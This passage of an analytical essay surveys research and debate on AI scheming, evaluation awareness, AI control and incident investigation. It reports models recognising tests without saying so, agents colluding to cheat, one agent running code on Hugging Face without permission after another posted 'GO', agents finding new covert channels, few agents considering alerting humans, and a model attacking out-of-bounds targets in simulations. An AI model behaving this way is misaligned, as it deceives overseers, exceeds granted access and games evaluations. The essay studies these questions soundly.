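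The method works only if the model writes its suspicion down. *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, an overview from 2026, reports that Claude Mythos Preview sometimes behaved as if it had recognised a test without mentioning this in its written reasoning. According to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, a laboratory in Singapore also found the problem in several Chinese models.

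Testers have responded by making their tests more realistic. For its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI simulated a coding agent at work inside an AI company, and models considered the possibility of a test much less often there than in an existing set of tests. If models keep getting better at spotting tests, testers will have to keep making them more realistic. This somewhat resembles a battle of wits, although a model can recognise a test without plotting anything, as a student recognises an exam question.

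The agents in the July attack also worked together, dividing up the tasks, and one coordinated much of the cheating. OpenAI had assumed that separate agents would stay separate, which is the mistake the President makes about the two computers in *Colossus*. One agent hesitated because it had no permission to run code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO". Some agents refused to take part, but Platformer reports that the investigators' search found only three to six cases in which an agent even briefly considered alerting a human.

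Researchers in a field called AI control design monitoring and limits that are meant to work even if the model is acting against the people who run it.

### *Lessons from a Chimp*

Researchers disagree about how much the evidence of scheming proves. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, define scheming as "covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals" and compare research on it to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. They work at AISI and do not dismiss the danger.

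The ape research began with great excitement. A chimpanzee called Washoe, who had learned more than 100 signs, saw a swan for the first time and signed "water bird". The psychologist Herb Terrace recorded his own chimpanzee, Nim, counted his signs, and found that the trainers had been prompting him without realising it. Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs begging for an orange. The idea that the animals made signs until they got what they wanted explained the results at least as well as grammar did.

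Summerfield and colleagues think research on scheming has repeated several of these mistakes, including relying on anecdotes. In one famous story, GPT-4 pretended to be blind so that a worker hired online would solve a CAPTCHA. People who repeat the story seldom mention that a researcher suggested the hiring site and did the browsing for the model.

Another mistake is to leave out a proper comparison. In one study, researchers instructed a model to answer dangerous questions wrongly, and it did. They presented this as a warning that models might hide their abilities, but an obedient model would do the same. Summerfield and colleagues suggest repeating such experiments with harmless stories. A model that wavers between instructions to finish a task and to shut down sounds frightening, but the same wavering over which of two desserts to recommend would not.

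They also object to language that credits models with knowledge and intentions. In one study, models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real conversations, and the researchers concluded that the models often know when they are being tested. Summerfield and colleagues reply that a program can sort indoor photographs from outdoor ones without knowing whether its own computer is indoors. They note that newspapers often mention Skynet when reporting such findings.

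A researcher who had worked on several of the criticised studies agreed that claims about how often models misbehave need good comparisons. He defended the studies that look for failures, because a single counterexample refutes the claim that a model always follows its rules. He also defended the use of words like "wants" and "believes". If a model is playing a character, these words may describe the character accurately, and the character is what users deal with. This seems right, as long as nobody assumes that the model will play the same character everywhere.

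Summerfield and colleagues also consider the objection that scheming would be so dangerous that people should act on weak evidence. They answer that the size of a danger should not affect how people judge the evidence for it. That is true, but people can reasonably take precautions against dangers they think unlikely, as they do when they insure a house against fire.

Evidence since 2025 is mixed. Hobbhahn's experiment partly answers the complaint about evaluation awareness, because changing the model's reasoning about tests changed its behaviour. AISI has also produced the kind of comparison its staff had asked for. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that GPT-6 Astra carried out an unauthorised attack in 29.2% of simulated runs, against 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra sometimes reasoned that a target was out of bounds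 and attacked it anyway. But the tests were simulations without OpenAI's usual safeguards, and AISI acknowledges that the model may have behaved differently because it recognised that they were simulations.

The attack on Hugging Face is harder to dismiss as an anecdote, because the investigators had about 1,300 transcripts and nobody had written a story designed to tempt the agents into it. Yet the simple explanation, which requires no secret ambition, still fits well. Summerfield and colleagues compare the apes' behaviour to reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended way to earn a high score, and OpenAI explains much of what its agents did the same way.

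*Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* points out that models which reason at length sometimes cheat, but their written reasoning during ordinary training shows no sign that they behave well to protect long-term goals. The July transcripts contain a lot of cheating and little sign of such goals. This is reassuring about Bostrom's treacherous turn, but only to the extent that models write down all their reasoning.

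### What each picture leads people to fund and neglect

Someone who thinks of misbehaving AI as faulty equipment will pay for better sandboxes, prompt reports and thorough inquiries. METR wants independent researchers to trace the causes of serious incidents, including whether particular training runs had rewarded the behaviour (The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*). Its own inquiry into the July attack fell well short of that, since OpenAI chose the dates it covered and the agreed terms excluded the effectiveness of the company's safeguards. METR and Redwood Research took no payment for the inquiry. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* called for the kind of access that American air accident investigators get.

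The comparison with air accidents is limited because a crack in a wing does not adapt to repairs, whereas AI agents can find ways around a fix. After OpenAI rebuilt the service its agents had misused, the agents found another way to communicate within days. Anyone who treats each incident as a separate fault is likely to underestimate their ability to adapt, even if the agents are only trying to get a high score.

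Someone who thinks of AI as an opponent will worry about a model that passes every test and then turns on its makers, and will fund better tests, research on deception and close monitoring. OpenAI has taken some steps in this direction. Kwon told the Australian hearing that a "low double-digit percentage" of its computing power now goes to improving alignment, and the company was spending more than $500,000 a day to search its records for past incidents.

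Seeing oversight as a battle of wits makes it easy to neglect dull work, such as deciding who reads an alert, giving agents a way to report that a task is impossible, and telling victims about an incident. Better detectors of deception would not have shortened the 29 days between OpenAI recording the Medicare breach and sending its email. Australia is considering a law that would make reporting such incidents compulsory, and OpenAI says it would welcome one.
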